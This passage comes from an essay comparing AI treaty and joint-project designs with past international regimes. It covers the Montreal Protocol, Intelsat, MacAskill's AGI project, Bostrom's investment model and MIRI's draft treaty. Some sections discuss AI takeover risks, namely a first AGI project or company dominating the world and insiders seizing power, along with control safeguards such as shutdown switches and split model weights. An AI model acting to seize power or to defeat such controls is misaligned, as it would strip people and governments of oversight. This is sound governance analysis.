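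An AI treaty could borrow the right to renegotiate and the right to retaliate. If state B wanted a higher cap on its training compute, it could offer state A more inspections or other compensation, and A could withdraw an equivalent concession if the two failed to agree. Renegotiation would suit compute caps, which will need frequent changes. If B broke its cap, A could withhold a set number of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest something similar, a registry of chipmaking equipment whose managers could deny parts to violators.

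It would be hard to decide how many chips compensate for one forbidden training run. Unlike cattle, a small extra risk of catastrophe has no market price, and much of that risk would fall on countries outside the bargain. Retaliating in kind would make things worse, because A would answer B's dangerous training run with one of its own. Withholding chips is better because it hurts B without endangering anyone else.

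WTO procedure is also far too slow for governing advanced AI. The meat-label dispute took seven years, and WTO rulings normally give no compensation for harm done in the meantime. If the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would grow about 600-fold in seven years.

National security could be an even bigger obstacle. The GATT lets members take measures they consider necessary for their essential security interests in certain circumstances. When China complained to the WTO in December 2022 about American export controls on advanced chips, the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security. An AI treaty with an equally broad exception would not bind its members on the most important points.

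### How the Montreal Protocol dealt with outsiders

In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which, as Finke notes, mostly committed them to research and left limits for later. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits in 1987, mainly on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These chemicals were used in refrigerators and spray cans, and they destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. A country that stayed out of the protocol could have kept making CFCs cheaply and won business from countries that stopped.

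Article 4 of the protocol made this less attractive. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect in 1989. They later stopped exporting CFCs to non-members and stopped buying products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Non-members that could show they were keeping the limits were exempt, so the pressure fell on countries that used CFCs freely.

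In the earlier example of ten countries, based on Scott Barrett's work, a country that restrains itself loses 3.5 and gets back 1, so it is 2.5 better off staying out. Suppose each member's trade limits reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.4. With six members, the outsider loses 2.4 and is still slightly better off outside. With seven, it loses 2.8 and is better off joining. Trade limits can therefore help a treaty grow when it would otherwise lose members, but only after enough countries have joined for other reasons.

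Poorer countries objected that they had done little to cause ozone depletion. The Montreal Protocol gave a ten-year grace period to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year. China and India wanted money as well. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from the rest, and neither group can outvote the other. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion.

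Governments have cut the ozone-depleting substances covered by the Montreal Protocol by about 99% from their peak, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066. Finke counts 197 ratifying states, none of which has withdrawn. A two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed members can speed up the phase-out of a substance already on the list, and the decision binds the minority without new ratification. Developed countries used this procedure to move their deadline for phasing out CFCs from 2000 to 1996.

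The Montreal Protocol's designers were also lucky. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. The health benefits of cutting CFC use were so large that the United States probably stood to gain by cutting its own use even if other countries did nothing. It is hard to know how well the trade limits and the fund would have worked without these advantages.

Greenhouse gases come from nearly every part of the economy, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 has no trade restrictions to press outsiders into joining. Each country must submit a target of its own choosing and take steps towards it, but has no obligation to meet it. Nearly every state joined on these terms. New targets were due in February 2025, but only 57 of 194 parties had submitted theirs by that September, Finke reports. The United States left, rejoined, and gave notice to leave again. The UN Environment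 Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would warm the planet by about 2.8°C this century, compared with the agreement's goal of well below 2°C.

An AI treaty modeled on the Paris Agreement would have each government write its own safety plan. It would be easy to negotiate and might expose a few laggards, but it would do little about a race. A treaty modeled on the Montreal Protocol would have members sell advanced chips and chipmaking machines only to each other, or to outsiders that could show they were keeping the limits. The threat of losing access to this equipment would be serious as long as Taiwan, the Netherlands and a few others dominate the supply, but it would weaken against China as China's own chip industry grew.

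A grace period would be more dangerous for AI than it was for CFCs. Countries with few refrigerators did limited damage in ten years, but a country free to ignore a training cap for even two years might overtake everyone else. Latecomers could therefore have extra time to set up regulators and reporting, but probably not to obey the cap.

The other difficulty is the lack of substitutes. A refrigerator maker could stop using CFCs and still sell refrigerators, but no safer product can yet do the work of a more capable AI model. A fund would therefore have to compensate companies or countries for the growth they gave up, which could cost far more than $4 billion. Air sampling can also reveal cheating on CFCs, but it can't detect an illegal training run. In 2018 scientists reported an unexplained increase in emissions of one banned CFC. Other scientists traced much of it to eastern China, and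 emissions then fell sharply.

### Who may mine the deep seabed

Much of the ocean floor lies outside every country's jurisdiction, and parts of it are rich in nodules containing nickel, cobalt and manganese. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares this seabed the common heritage of mankind and puts mining under the International Seabed Authority. To mine there, a company must have a sponsoring state and apply to the Authority for a contract.

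Developing countries had little of the technology but most of the votes at the negotiations, and they used those votes to secure favorable terms. Under Part XI of the convention, an applicant had to propose two sites of equal estimated value. The Authority would assign one to the applicant and reserve the other for developing countries or for the Authority's own mining company, the Enterprise. Miners might also have to sell their technology to the Enterprise, member states would help pay for the Enterprise's first mine, and a ceiling on production would protect countries that mined the same metals on land. After some years, three-quarters of the members could change the system, and the changes would bind all members.

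The United States voted against the convention, and Britain and West Germany refused to sign. By the time the convention had enough ratifications to enter into force, nearly all of them had come from developing countries. It would have given those countries the right to share in a new industry, but no member was able to start one.

A 1994 agreement dropped the production ceiling and the compulsory sale of technology but kept the reserved sites. Governments no longer had to finance the Enterprise, which would have to begin through joint ventures. The agreement also changed the voting on the Authority's 36-member Council. Major consumers of the metals, major investors in mining and major exporters each have a group of four seats, and the developing countries in the remaining seats form another group. A majority within any one group can block a substantive decision. The United States could have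 a permanent seat in the consumer group if it joined.

Most industrial countries then joined, including Britain, Germany and Japan. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate never approved it. The revision suggests that those who can exploit a resource can demand better terms from those who can only withhold consent. The American absence shows that even generous concessions may not bring in the strongest state.

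That gap now matters. By July 2026 the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts, and more than 40 governments opposed mining until scientists know more about the risks, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) by the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that shares the governments' view. The Council met that month and again put off adopting rules for commercial mining (Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*). A Canadian firm, The Metals Company, has applied to the United States for permission to mine in international waters under a 1980 American law and expects an answer by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Two of the firm's subsidiaries, which hold exploration contracts from the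 Authority, are suing it in the first contentious case before the Seabed Disputes Chamber (EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*, 2026).

A state outside a treaty may still have some duties. In *The plume carries no flag*, Mathlouthi (2026) separates the convention's rules on who gets the minerals, which the United States never accepted, from its rules on pollution. Mathlouthi argues that the duties to prevent pollution and to assess environmental effects beforehand bind the United States anyway, as customary law, and that clouds of sediment will spread beyond licensed sites. A lawyer could similarly argue that a state outside an AI treaty must take care that its models do not harm other countries. That argument would be worth making, but a general duty of care is a poor replacement for a cap.

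### Satellite orbits and frequencies

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, so a dish on the ground can point at it without moving. Satellites that sit too close together and use the same frequencies interfere with each other. Governments coordinate orbital positions and frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and under its main rule whoever files first has priority. A later applicant must show that its satellite won't interfere with those that have earlier rights. A government normally has seven years from filing to bring the frequencies into use, or it loses its priority.

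A first-come, first-served rule encourages investment, but it was bound to favour rich countries. In 1976 a group of equatorial states claimed to own the orbit above their territory. Other countries ignored the claim, since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids national claims to outer space. The equatorial states had more success at the ITU, whose constitution calls for equitable access to frequencies and orbits. In 1988 ITU members adopted a plan that reserves at least one orbital position for each country in certain frequency bands, whether or not the country has a satellite to put there. Earlier filings still take priority in most other bands.

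Both rules produce odd results. Tonga, which had no space programme, applied for 16 orbital positions in the late 1980s, settled for six after other users protested, and began leasing them. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites in low orbits. To discourage claims for satellites that are never launched, the ITU decided in 2019 to require operators of large constellations to launch 10% of their satellites within two years after the seven-year deadline, half within five years and all within seven.

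A treaty that limited the number of very large training runs would create a similar shortage, and someone would have to allocate the permitted runs. Suppose the treaty allowed ten a year. If they were first come, first served, American companies would probably take most. The parties could instead allot eight according to present capacity and reserve two for other countries. A country with no developer of its own might rent out its share, as Tonga did, which would bring in money but leave it as dependent on foreign models as before.

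Deadlines like the ITU's would be a mistake in an AI treaty, because a state that had to use its quota or lose it would have a reason to run training it didn't need. The treaty ought to let states keep unused rights, or pay them to give some up.

The comparison with AI is weakest on ownership. The seabed and Earth's orbits can plausibly be called common property because nobody made them, but companies paid for their chips and models. These companies would regard a duty to share them as confiscation, much as mining companies regarded the forced sale of technology. The Seabed Authority's voting groups seem a more useful model. An AI body could have separate groups for states with frontier developers, states that supply chips, and all other states, each able to block changes its members could not accept. These vetoes would make change difficult, as the Authority's unfinished mining rules show.

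### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

Influenza viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need fresh samples. National laboratories used to send these to a WHO network free of charge. In early 2007 Indonesia, then suffering the world's worst outbreak of H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending them. Its government complained that foreign companies would use Indonesian viruses to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

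The WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. The framework is not a treaty, but it includes a standard contract that binds any company that signs it. To receive samples of potentially pandemic influenza from the WHO network, a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must accept at least two of these six obligations:

- to donate at least 10% of its vaccine output to the WHO during a pandemic
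- to reserve at least 10% of that output for the WHO at affordable prices
- to donate an agreed quantity of antiviral drugs
- to reserve an agreed quantity of antiviral drugs at affordable prices
- to license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
- to license its technology without royalties

The WHO can negotiate the percentages within a range of 5% to 20%. Companies that use the network also pay a total of about $28 million a year, half of the network's estimated running costs when the scheme began.

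By the WHO's count, the contracts have secured more than 400 million doses of vaccine for a future influenza pandemic. No such pandemic has happened since 2011, so nobody knows whether the companies will deliver or whether their governments will let them. In March 2021 Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine to Australia, although the manufacturer was willing to send it.

The framework covers only influenza, so it did not apply to Covid-19. On 20 May 2025, the WHO's members adopted a successor that is meant to be broader, a legally binding treaty called the Pandemic Agreement. It sets a target for participating manufacturers to make 20% of their relevant products available to the WHO in a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as donations. But governments left the details to an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, and the agreement cannot open for signature until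 they adopt the annex.

WHO member states missed their first deadline for the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) in May 2026 and gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes competing designs from the Africa Group and the European Union. Both include a network of laboratories and binding contracts, but they differ on who would hold samples and genetic data, and on when a user would begin to owe something in return. Governments also disagree about whether the annex should contain the full contracts or only minimum terms, which the WHO would then negotiate with each manufacturer. More than 80 countries have put forward draft contracts of their own. A note in the draft discussed in September raised the possibility of excluding influenza viruses, which would presumably leave them to the 2011 influenza framework, according to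 *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). In November members repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027, according to *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026).

Contracts have a major advantage over treaties because they can bind a company whose government refuses to take part. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, but an American vaccine maker must still honor any contract it has signed. An international AI body could likewise sign contracts in which developers promise safety tests, early warning of dangerous capabilities or cheap access for poorer countries.

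The body would need something to offer in return, and the comparison is weakest here. Vaccine makers sign because the WHO network has viruses they want, but no international organisation controls anything that frontier AI developers need as badly. Governments could give the body something to trade, perhaps public data, shared intelligence about cyberattacks or a say in who receives chips. They could also pay companies directly. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Operation Warp Speed, in which the United States gave drug companies billions of dollars for Covid-19 vaccines on condition that they met milestones. But the leading AI companies already raise enormous sums from investors, so public money would influence them less.

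Digital copying makes such an exchange harder to protect. The influenza contract applies when a company receives a physical sample, but a laboratory can now make some vaccines from a virus's genetic sequence without signing for a sample. This is one reason sequence data have caused so much trouble in the negotiations over the new annex. If an AI body offered model weights in return for promises, it would have to keep the weights from leaking, because a company that could download a copy elsewhere would not need to promise anything.

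## Could states own and run advanced AI together?

An international AI body would have far more to bargain with if it owned the most capable models. Several researchers have proposed that governments jointly finance, build and control such models. The best precedent is Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its allies built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States had the money and technology to build the network alone, but chose to share ownership and some control.

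### How governments bargained over Intelsat

President Kennedy committed the United States to a global satellite system in May 1961. Congress finished passing the Communications Satellite Act on 27 August 1962, according to a chronology by COMSAT, the private company the act created to build the system with foreign partners. Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill explain the American motives in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own satellites, which would have mainly served the profitable traffic between America and Europe. The US government wanted to reach developing countries too, partly to win them over in the Cold War. It also needed other governments to allow ground stations on their territory and reserve radio frequencies.

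European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The United States insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. It kept the talks out of the United Nations, where it expected developing countries to demand one vote per country. The parties opened an interim agreement for signature in August 1964, only two years after the act.

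The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gave each member a quota that set its share of the costs, the property and the votes. The negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of international telephone traffic but also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share.

Hadshar and MacAskill say that share started at 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, but the two figures are inconsistent. Later members could take up to 17% of the votes, with every founder's quota shrinking in proportion, and 60.1% reduced by 17% is 49.9%, just short of a majority. The 1964 text gives the American quota as 61.0%, and the 19 quotas it lists add up to 100% only with that figure. Reduced by 17%, it comes to 50.6%, so the United States did have a guaranteed slim majority.

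Ordinary decisions needed only a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. For 14 kinds of major decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own votes by at least 12.5 percentage points. The European members together held 30.5% of the votes and the other three allies, Canada, Australia and Japan, held 8.5%, so a united Europe could block a major decision. But if the members had not agreed after 60 days, the required margin fell to 8.5 points for some decisions needed to get the first global system working. The other three allies had just enough votes to supply that margin, so Europe could delay the system but not stop it. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

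In return, the Europeans got a promise of new terms later. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so a later negotiation would favour Europe. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Talks on the definitive agreements began that year, but the agreements didn't take effect until February 1973, three years after the target date. The delay suited the United States because the interim terms stayed in force until then.

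The United States still gave up a good deal of control. The new treaty, INTELSAT's *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation* (1971), based each member's votes on its use of the satellites. No member's representative, called a governor, could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. A substantive decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. With 40% of the votes, the United States could prevent a two-thirds majority, but it could not block a decision that all but three governors supported. COMSAT also had to hand over management of the system by 1979.

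Intelsat's members had protected it from most competition, but private satellites and fibre-optic cables eventually made that protection hard to justify. President Reagan opened the American market to rival international systems in 1984. In *Telecommunications*, testimony to Congress for the US Government Accountability Office, Hecker (2005) says that Intelsat's own decision-makers also found an intergovernmental body too cumbersome to keep up with the market. They turned Intelsat into a private company in July 2001.

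### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill proposed a similar organisation for AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). He presents the proposal as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The aim is to give one project a large enough lead to pause for months at a dangerous point without being overtaken, while preventing any single country from controlling the result.

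Nine states would be founders. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with one another. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because chipmakers depend on their industries. Taiwan would not be a founder, despite its chip factories, because MacAskill thinks its absence would make China more likely to join. China, Taiwan and large companies could become ordinary members.

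Under the draft treaty, members would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project unless the project approved them. Inspectors would check that the resulting models could not do much to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more companies to develop its own models, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt.

A state that did not join but also did not train frontier models would be "in good standing" and would get cheap access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. The members would cut all other states off from trade in AI and AI-related products, much as the Montreal Protocol cut outsiders off from trade in CFCs. Like the first Intelsat agreement, these terms would be temporary. The members would replace them within five years of building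 AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

### Could the United States outvote everyone?

The proposal gives the United States 52% of the equity and the eight other founders 15% between them. It reserves 10% for states in good standing and offers the remaining 23% for sale. Votes follow equity, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what principles to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

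If every share carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds, nearly as many as the other founders hold in total. But companies and individuals can buy the last 23%, and they would get no votes. MacAskill does not explain how the project would then count votes. If private buyers took the whole 23%, the project could recalculate the shares among the holders who can vote.

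| | Equity | Votes if governments buy the 23% | Votes if companies buy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 52% | 52% | 67.5% |
| **Eight other founders** | 15% | 15% | 19.5% |
| **States in good standing** | 10% | 10% | 13.0% |
| **Buyers of the rest** | 23% | 23% | None |

The United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting points, or 67.5%, enough to pass the two-thirds test on its own. Only the need for the founders' consent would then restrain it. Other governments could keep the US share below two-thirds by buying slightly more than one of the remaining 23 points.

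The problem could be larger, because the proposal describes influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If states in good standing get no votes with their 10%, the United States would have 52 of 67 points, or 77.6%. Other governments would then have to buy more than 11 of the 23 points to bring its share below two-thirds. The project would also sell the equity in stages, so the United States might have a two-thirds majority early on, regardless of who eventually bought the rest.

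MacAskill may not intend any recalculation. If the threshold stayed at two-thirds of all the equity, the United States would still need those 14.7 points from others. The treaty would have to specify whether to recalculate, because the draft in his appendix omits the founders' separate consent and requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions, including treaty amendments. With recalculation, the draft's literal wording would let the United States rewrite the treaty by itself. Intelsat's rule avoided this danger by requiring a fixed number of votes on top of the largest member's own, whatever that member's share.

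### Shutdown switches and divided models

Votes would mean little if the United States could seize the project once it had AGI, so the proposal includes physical safeguards. Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding states, and the leaders of all the founding states would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders. It could use a technique called secret sharing, which splits a key so that any six of the nine holders, but no fewer, can reconstruct it.

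In a note to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the proposal, MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept foreign access to the switches. Each founder could instead own a fixed share of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. This would be a weaker deterrent, because the United States would still have its half, which would probably be enough to keep running the models.

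The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests another possibility in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Several countries would hold cryptographic keys and use them to send regular signals to the data centres, where the machines would stop if too few signals arrived. Halting the project would therefore take a large enough group of governments rather than a single nervous or hostile one.

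Dividing the weights protects stored copies better than copies in use. The project has to put the pieces back together to run a model, and half the machines running it would be in the United States. The arrangement would therefore depend on hardware that even the host government could not open or modify without the other states noticing.

### CERN, the United Nations and shareholders

Other proposals take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as their model. Member governments would run the research themselves, whereas an Intelsat-style project would hire companies to do it. Bostrom thinks such a project could be fairer than an American one and more agreeable to other great powers. But he expects it to need huge public funding and to have trouble matching the speed of private companies. Secrets would also be hard to keep with staff from many countries. CERN can tolerate leaks because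 its physics is not dangerous, but a stolen AI model could be. A joint laboratory that worked only on safety would avoid much of this difficulty, but it would give its members no control over what others built.

A project led by the United Nations would have the best claim to represent everyone and would be the most likely to include China. MacAskill rejects it as less feasible, and he also worries about deadlock in the Security Council and concessions to authoritarian governments. It would also be the hardest to secure if it recruited from nearly 200 countries.

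Bostrom's own model, open global investment, needs no new organisation. Private companies would develop AGI, regulated by their home government, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The home government would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreign shareholders to sell. In one version, a single American corporation absorbs its competitors with government help, and any one foreign country may own up to perhaps 20% of it. Shares with extra votes could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept common safety rules.

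Bostrom regards today's industry as a rough approximation of this model, which is the model's main advantage over a treaty organisation that might take years to set up. He also argues that the model would spread ownership more widely than an American state project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone owns the same amount, to 1, where one person owns everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, while Bostrom estimates world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is real, but both distributions are extremely unequal, and people with no savings would still own nothing directly.

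Bostrom's most interesting argument is that American law protects foreign partners better against broken promises if they are shareholders than if they rely on a treaty. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute, and foreign partners then have no remedy in American courts. But the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it. Bostrom's example of a broken agreement comes from the Manhattan Project, which was itself partly a joint venture. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing in 1944 that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the war, but in 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the technology.

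Property law is probably the better protection for an investor who wants money. It is much less useful to a government that wants influence over AGI or access to it, because the usual remedy is a payment. Bostrom mentions the Sioux, whose land the United States seized in the 1870s in breach of a treaty. The Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million in 1980, but the Sioux have refused it because they want the land. A shareholder could also keep its shares but lose most of the benefit of owning them. Bostrom accepts that the US government might restrict sales of the best models abroad, and that China might therefore keep its own AGI programme even if it had invested heavily in an American one.

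On the forum LessWrong, a reader who had turned down a chance to invest early in Anthropic also objected that the plan would reward founders and investors for having made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replied that people had invested under the existing rules, and that governments could still tax very large gains more heavily. Another reader asked what would stop a company from using its AGI to take over the world. Bostrom answered that either the company or its home government could refuse to go ahead with a dangerous system, while a state project has only one such check. But having two checks helps little if the company and the government want the same thing, and foreign shareholders would have little power to stop them.

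### Would joint control prevent a takeover?

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), Hadshar and MacAskill suggest that if AI systems that can do AI research improved one another very quickly, the first project to build AGI might soon be able to disarm every army and stop anyone else from catching up. That would make it a world government in effect. They do not think this is certain, but they want the project's rules to account for the possibility. They argue that a company's board was never designed to hold political power. In a coalition, each government has reason to demand checks on the others, and the rest can resist if one turns authoritarian.

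They also concede that a coalition that included the main chip suppliers would be harder to restrain from outside than a single government. Other countries might be able to restrain a single government by threatening war or refusing to supply it with chips. Joint ownership therefore adds checks inside the project but weakens those outside it, so a flaw in the voting rule would matter much more than it did for satellites. The project would also need officials who could challenge its managers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends having one team estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage of development and different people manage that risk. It also recommends planning in advance for an attempt by insiders to seize power.

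Hadshar and MacAskill also propose temporary terms, since they expect AGI to help people design better institutions. Intelsat's members did renegotiate, and the United States accepted fewer votes. But it had expected its position to weaken anyway, and it gave up only control of a telephone and television network. An American government that had gained a decisive lead through AGI might have no reason to honour a similar promise. This is the commitment problem again, and the shutdown switches would have to work just when the United States had most to gain by disabling them.

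### The place left for China

China could buy shares in MacAskill's proposed project but could not be a founder, because he presumes that the United States would not accept it as one. China would have to give up independent frontier training in return for a minority stake. Even if it bought all 23% of the shares available to it, the United States would have more than twice as many votes. Japan accepted 60% of the American limit on battleships and later came to resent it, and China would be accepting considerably worse terms.

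The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat and in 1971 launched a rival satellite system, Intersputnik, which stayed small and did Intelsat no harm. A rival AGI project could be much more damaging, because fear of being overtaken would deprive the joint project of the time to be careful that justified creating it. A coalition without China would need either a very large lead or a separate agreement with Beijing to limit training.

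Hadshar and MacAskill recognise that countries outside the project might steal models, neglect safety or even attack data centres if they expected the project to dominate them. They propose giving those countries large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. The benefits could start early, which would help. The assurances are less convincing because the members would have to keep them after becoming strong enough to ignore them.

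They defend excluding authoritarian governments from control partly by counting the people represented. Moving from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people multiplies that number by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it, by their estimate, only about tenfold. This is a fair argument for preferring a coalition to a dictator. It does not show that those excluded have little to complain about, and it is unlikely to persuade a Chinese government that has nuclear weapons and its own AI industry.

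### Would the United States join?

The United States is the hardest partner to win over, because it would give up the most. MacAskill argues that it would also gain, since allies would share the costs, their researchers would be more willing to take part, and the project would be first in line for chips and chipmaking machines. If that were not enough, the allies could threaten to withhold those machines, close their markets to American AI or start a competing project. His example of a successful competitor is Airbus, which several European countries set up partly to avoid an American monopoly in airliners.

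MacAskill grants that many of these threats are far from anything governments would consider today. He thinks they would become more realistic if leaders believed that AGI was close and that they might lose all their power to whoever built it. The Dutch and Japanese have more to bargain with than Europe had in 1964, when the United States did not depend on its allies' technology, but they also rely on the United States for their defence. Help with the costs is a weak inducement because American AI companies raise so much money privately. The White House has also said that it rejects central international control of AI.

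More equal bargaining power could also slow the talks. Hadshar and MacAskill note that the Intelsat negotiations were quick partly because Europe was too weak to hold out for better terms. The interim agreement came two years after the American law, which was fast for a treaty. But after two years of talks, an AI project might have to catch up with the companies it was meant to lead. Starting with a few allies and temporary terms would save time, as it did in 1964. Hiring existing companies would also save time, though they may well prefer to keep their own programmes.

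MacAskill has become more hesitant. In the newsletter version, he writes that he now expects a smaller burst of progress from AI systems improving AI software, and gives more weight to the chance that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI systems do what their developers intend. Both changes weaken the case for a single project. He still thinks it is worth working out a good design in advance, in case some event suddenly makes governments want one. Governments in a hurry would probably accept whatever terms the United States offered, and the requirement that founders separately consent to major decisions could easily be the first term dropped.

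## What would a treaty limiting AI development say, and when would it end?

Governments could also limit AI development without building anything together. The most complete draft of such a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that believes developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose fifteen articles that would stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as the danger lasts, possibly for decades. They accept that no government is ready to sign, but want a text available if that changes.

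### A treaty run by two governments

The United States and China would be the only founding members of the treaty's Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and oversee a technical body of inspectors and experts. Either government could therefore veto any decision, including a short-notice inspection of its own sites. Other countries could join the treaty and might later join the Council. Until then, they could only recommend amendments, and any amendment the Council adopted would take effect without their consent.

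| Function | Articles | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim and definitions** | I, II | No member builds superintelligence or lets anyone in its jurisdiction build it |
| **Institutions** | III | The Council and the technical body |
| **Limits** | IV, VIII | Ceilings on training and bans on some research |
| **Chips** | V, VI | Members move large groups of chips to declared sites, and the technical body tracks new ones from the factory |
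| **Checking** | VII, IX, X, XIII | Inspections, interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers, tests of new models |
| **Disputes and enforcement** | XI, XII | Consultation, then sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| **Change and exit** | XIV, XV | Amendment by the Council, a review every three years, withdrawal |

An earlier version of the draft accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. Article III of that version required members to create a new international agency, because AI has no equivalent of the IAEA.

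Article II of the current draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so members must presume that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An accuser would only have to prove that the training run was too large.

### How much training would stay legal

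Article IV sets three limits on training, and Article V sets one on chips. The chip limit uses the speed of one Nvidia H100 as its unit.

| Limit | Figure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitored Threshold** | 10²² FLOP | Anyone may train below it; larger runs need approval |
| **Strict Post-training Threshold** | 10²³ FLOP | No further training above this amount for models that predate the treaty |
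| **Strict Threshold** | 10²⁴ FLOP | No training above it |
| **Covered chip cluster** | More than 16 H100s | The chips must sit in a declared, monitored facility |

Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. A small company could therefore cross the lower threshold on unmonitored chips, but reaching the upper one would be impractical.

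The ceiling is lower than the amount of training computation developers were already using in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier at the time, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of that year. People could keep using these models, partly because many can already be downloaded by anyone, but nobody could improve them much by further training.

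Most current uses of AI would continue. Companies would keep their data centres and could still sell access to existing models. Research on applications such as drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis would stay legal. The technical body could also exempt projects it considered safe, such as self-driving cars, even from the 10²⁴ ceiling.

This permission to run existing models rests on a judgment Scher and colleagues made in August 2025 that the models available then did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading companies, so a treaty signed today would probably have to limit what existing models may be used for as well as what companies may train. Scher and colleagues warn that such controls would be more invasive.

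### Research that would have to stop

Capping compute leaves developers free to find better algorithms, so Article VIII restricts research too. It covers methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading a training run across unmonitored sites, and better ways of designing and making AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned research.

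Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative for AI. Steady progress in algorithms would eventually make dangerous AI possible on ordinary home computers, and governments could hardly monitor them all. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about sevenfold, roughly two years of ordinary gains. A different approach to AI might need few specialised chips.

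The number of people involved is small enough to make a ban conceivable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and many of them work on subjects close to those a ban would cover.

The ban would also raise a constitutional problem in the United States. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, even by a private person. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated free speech. Machine learning is a much larger and more open field than bomb design, so a court challenge would be almost certain.

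### What the United States and China would trade

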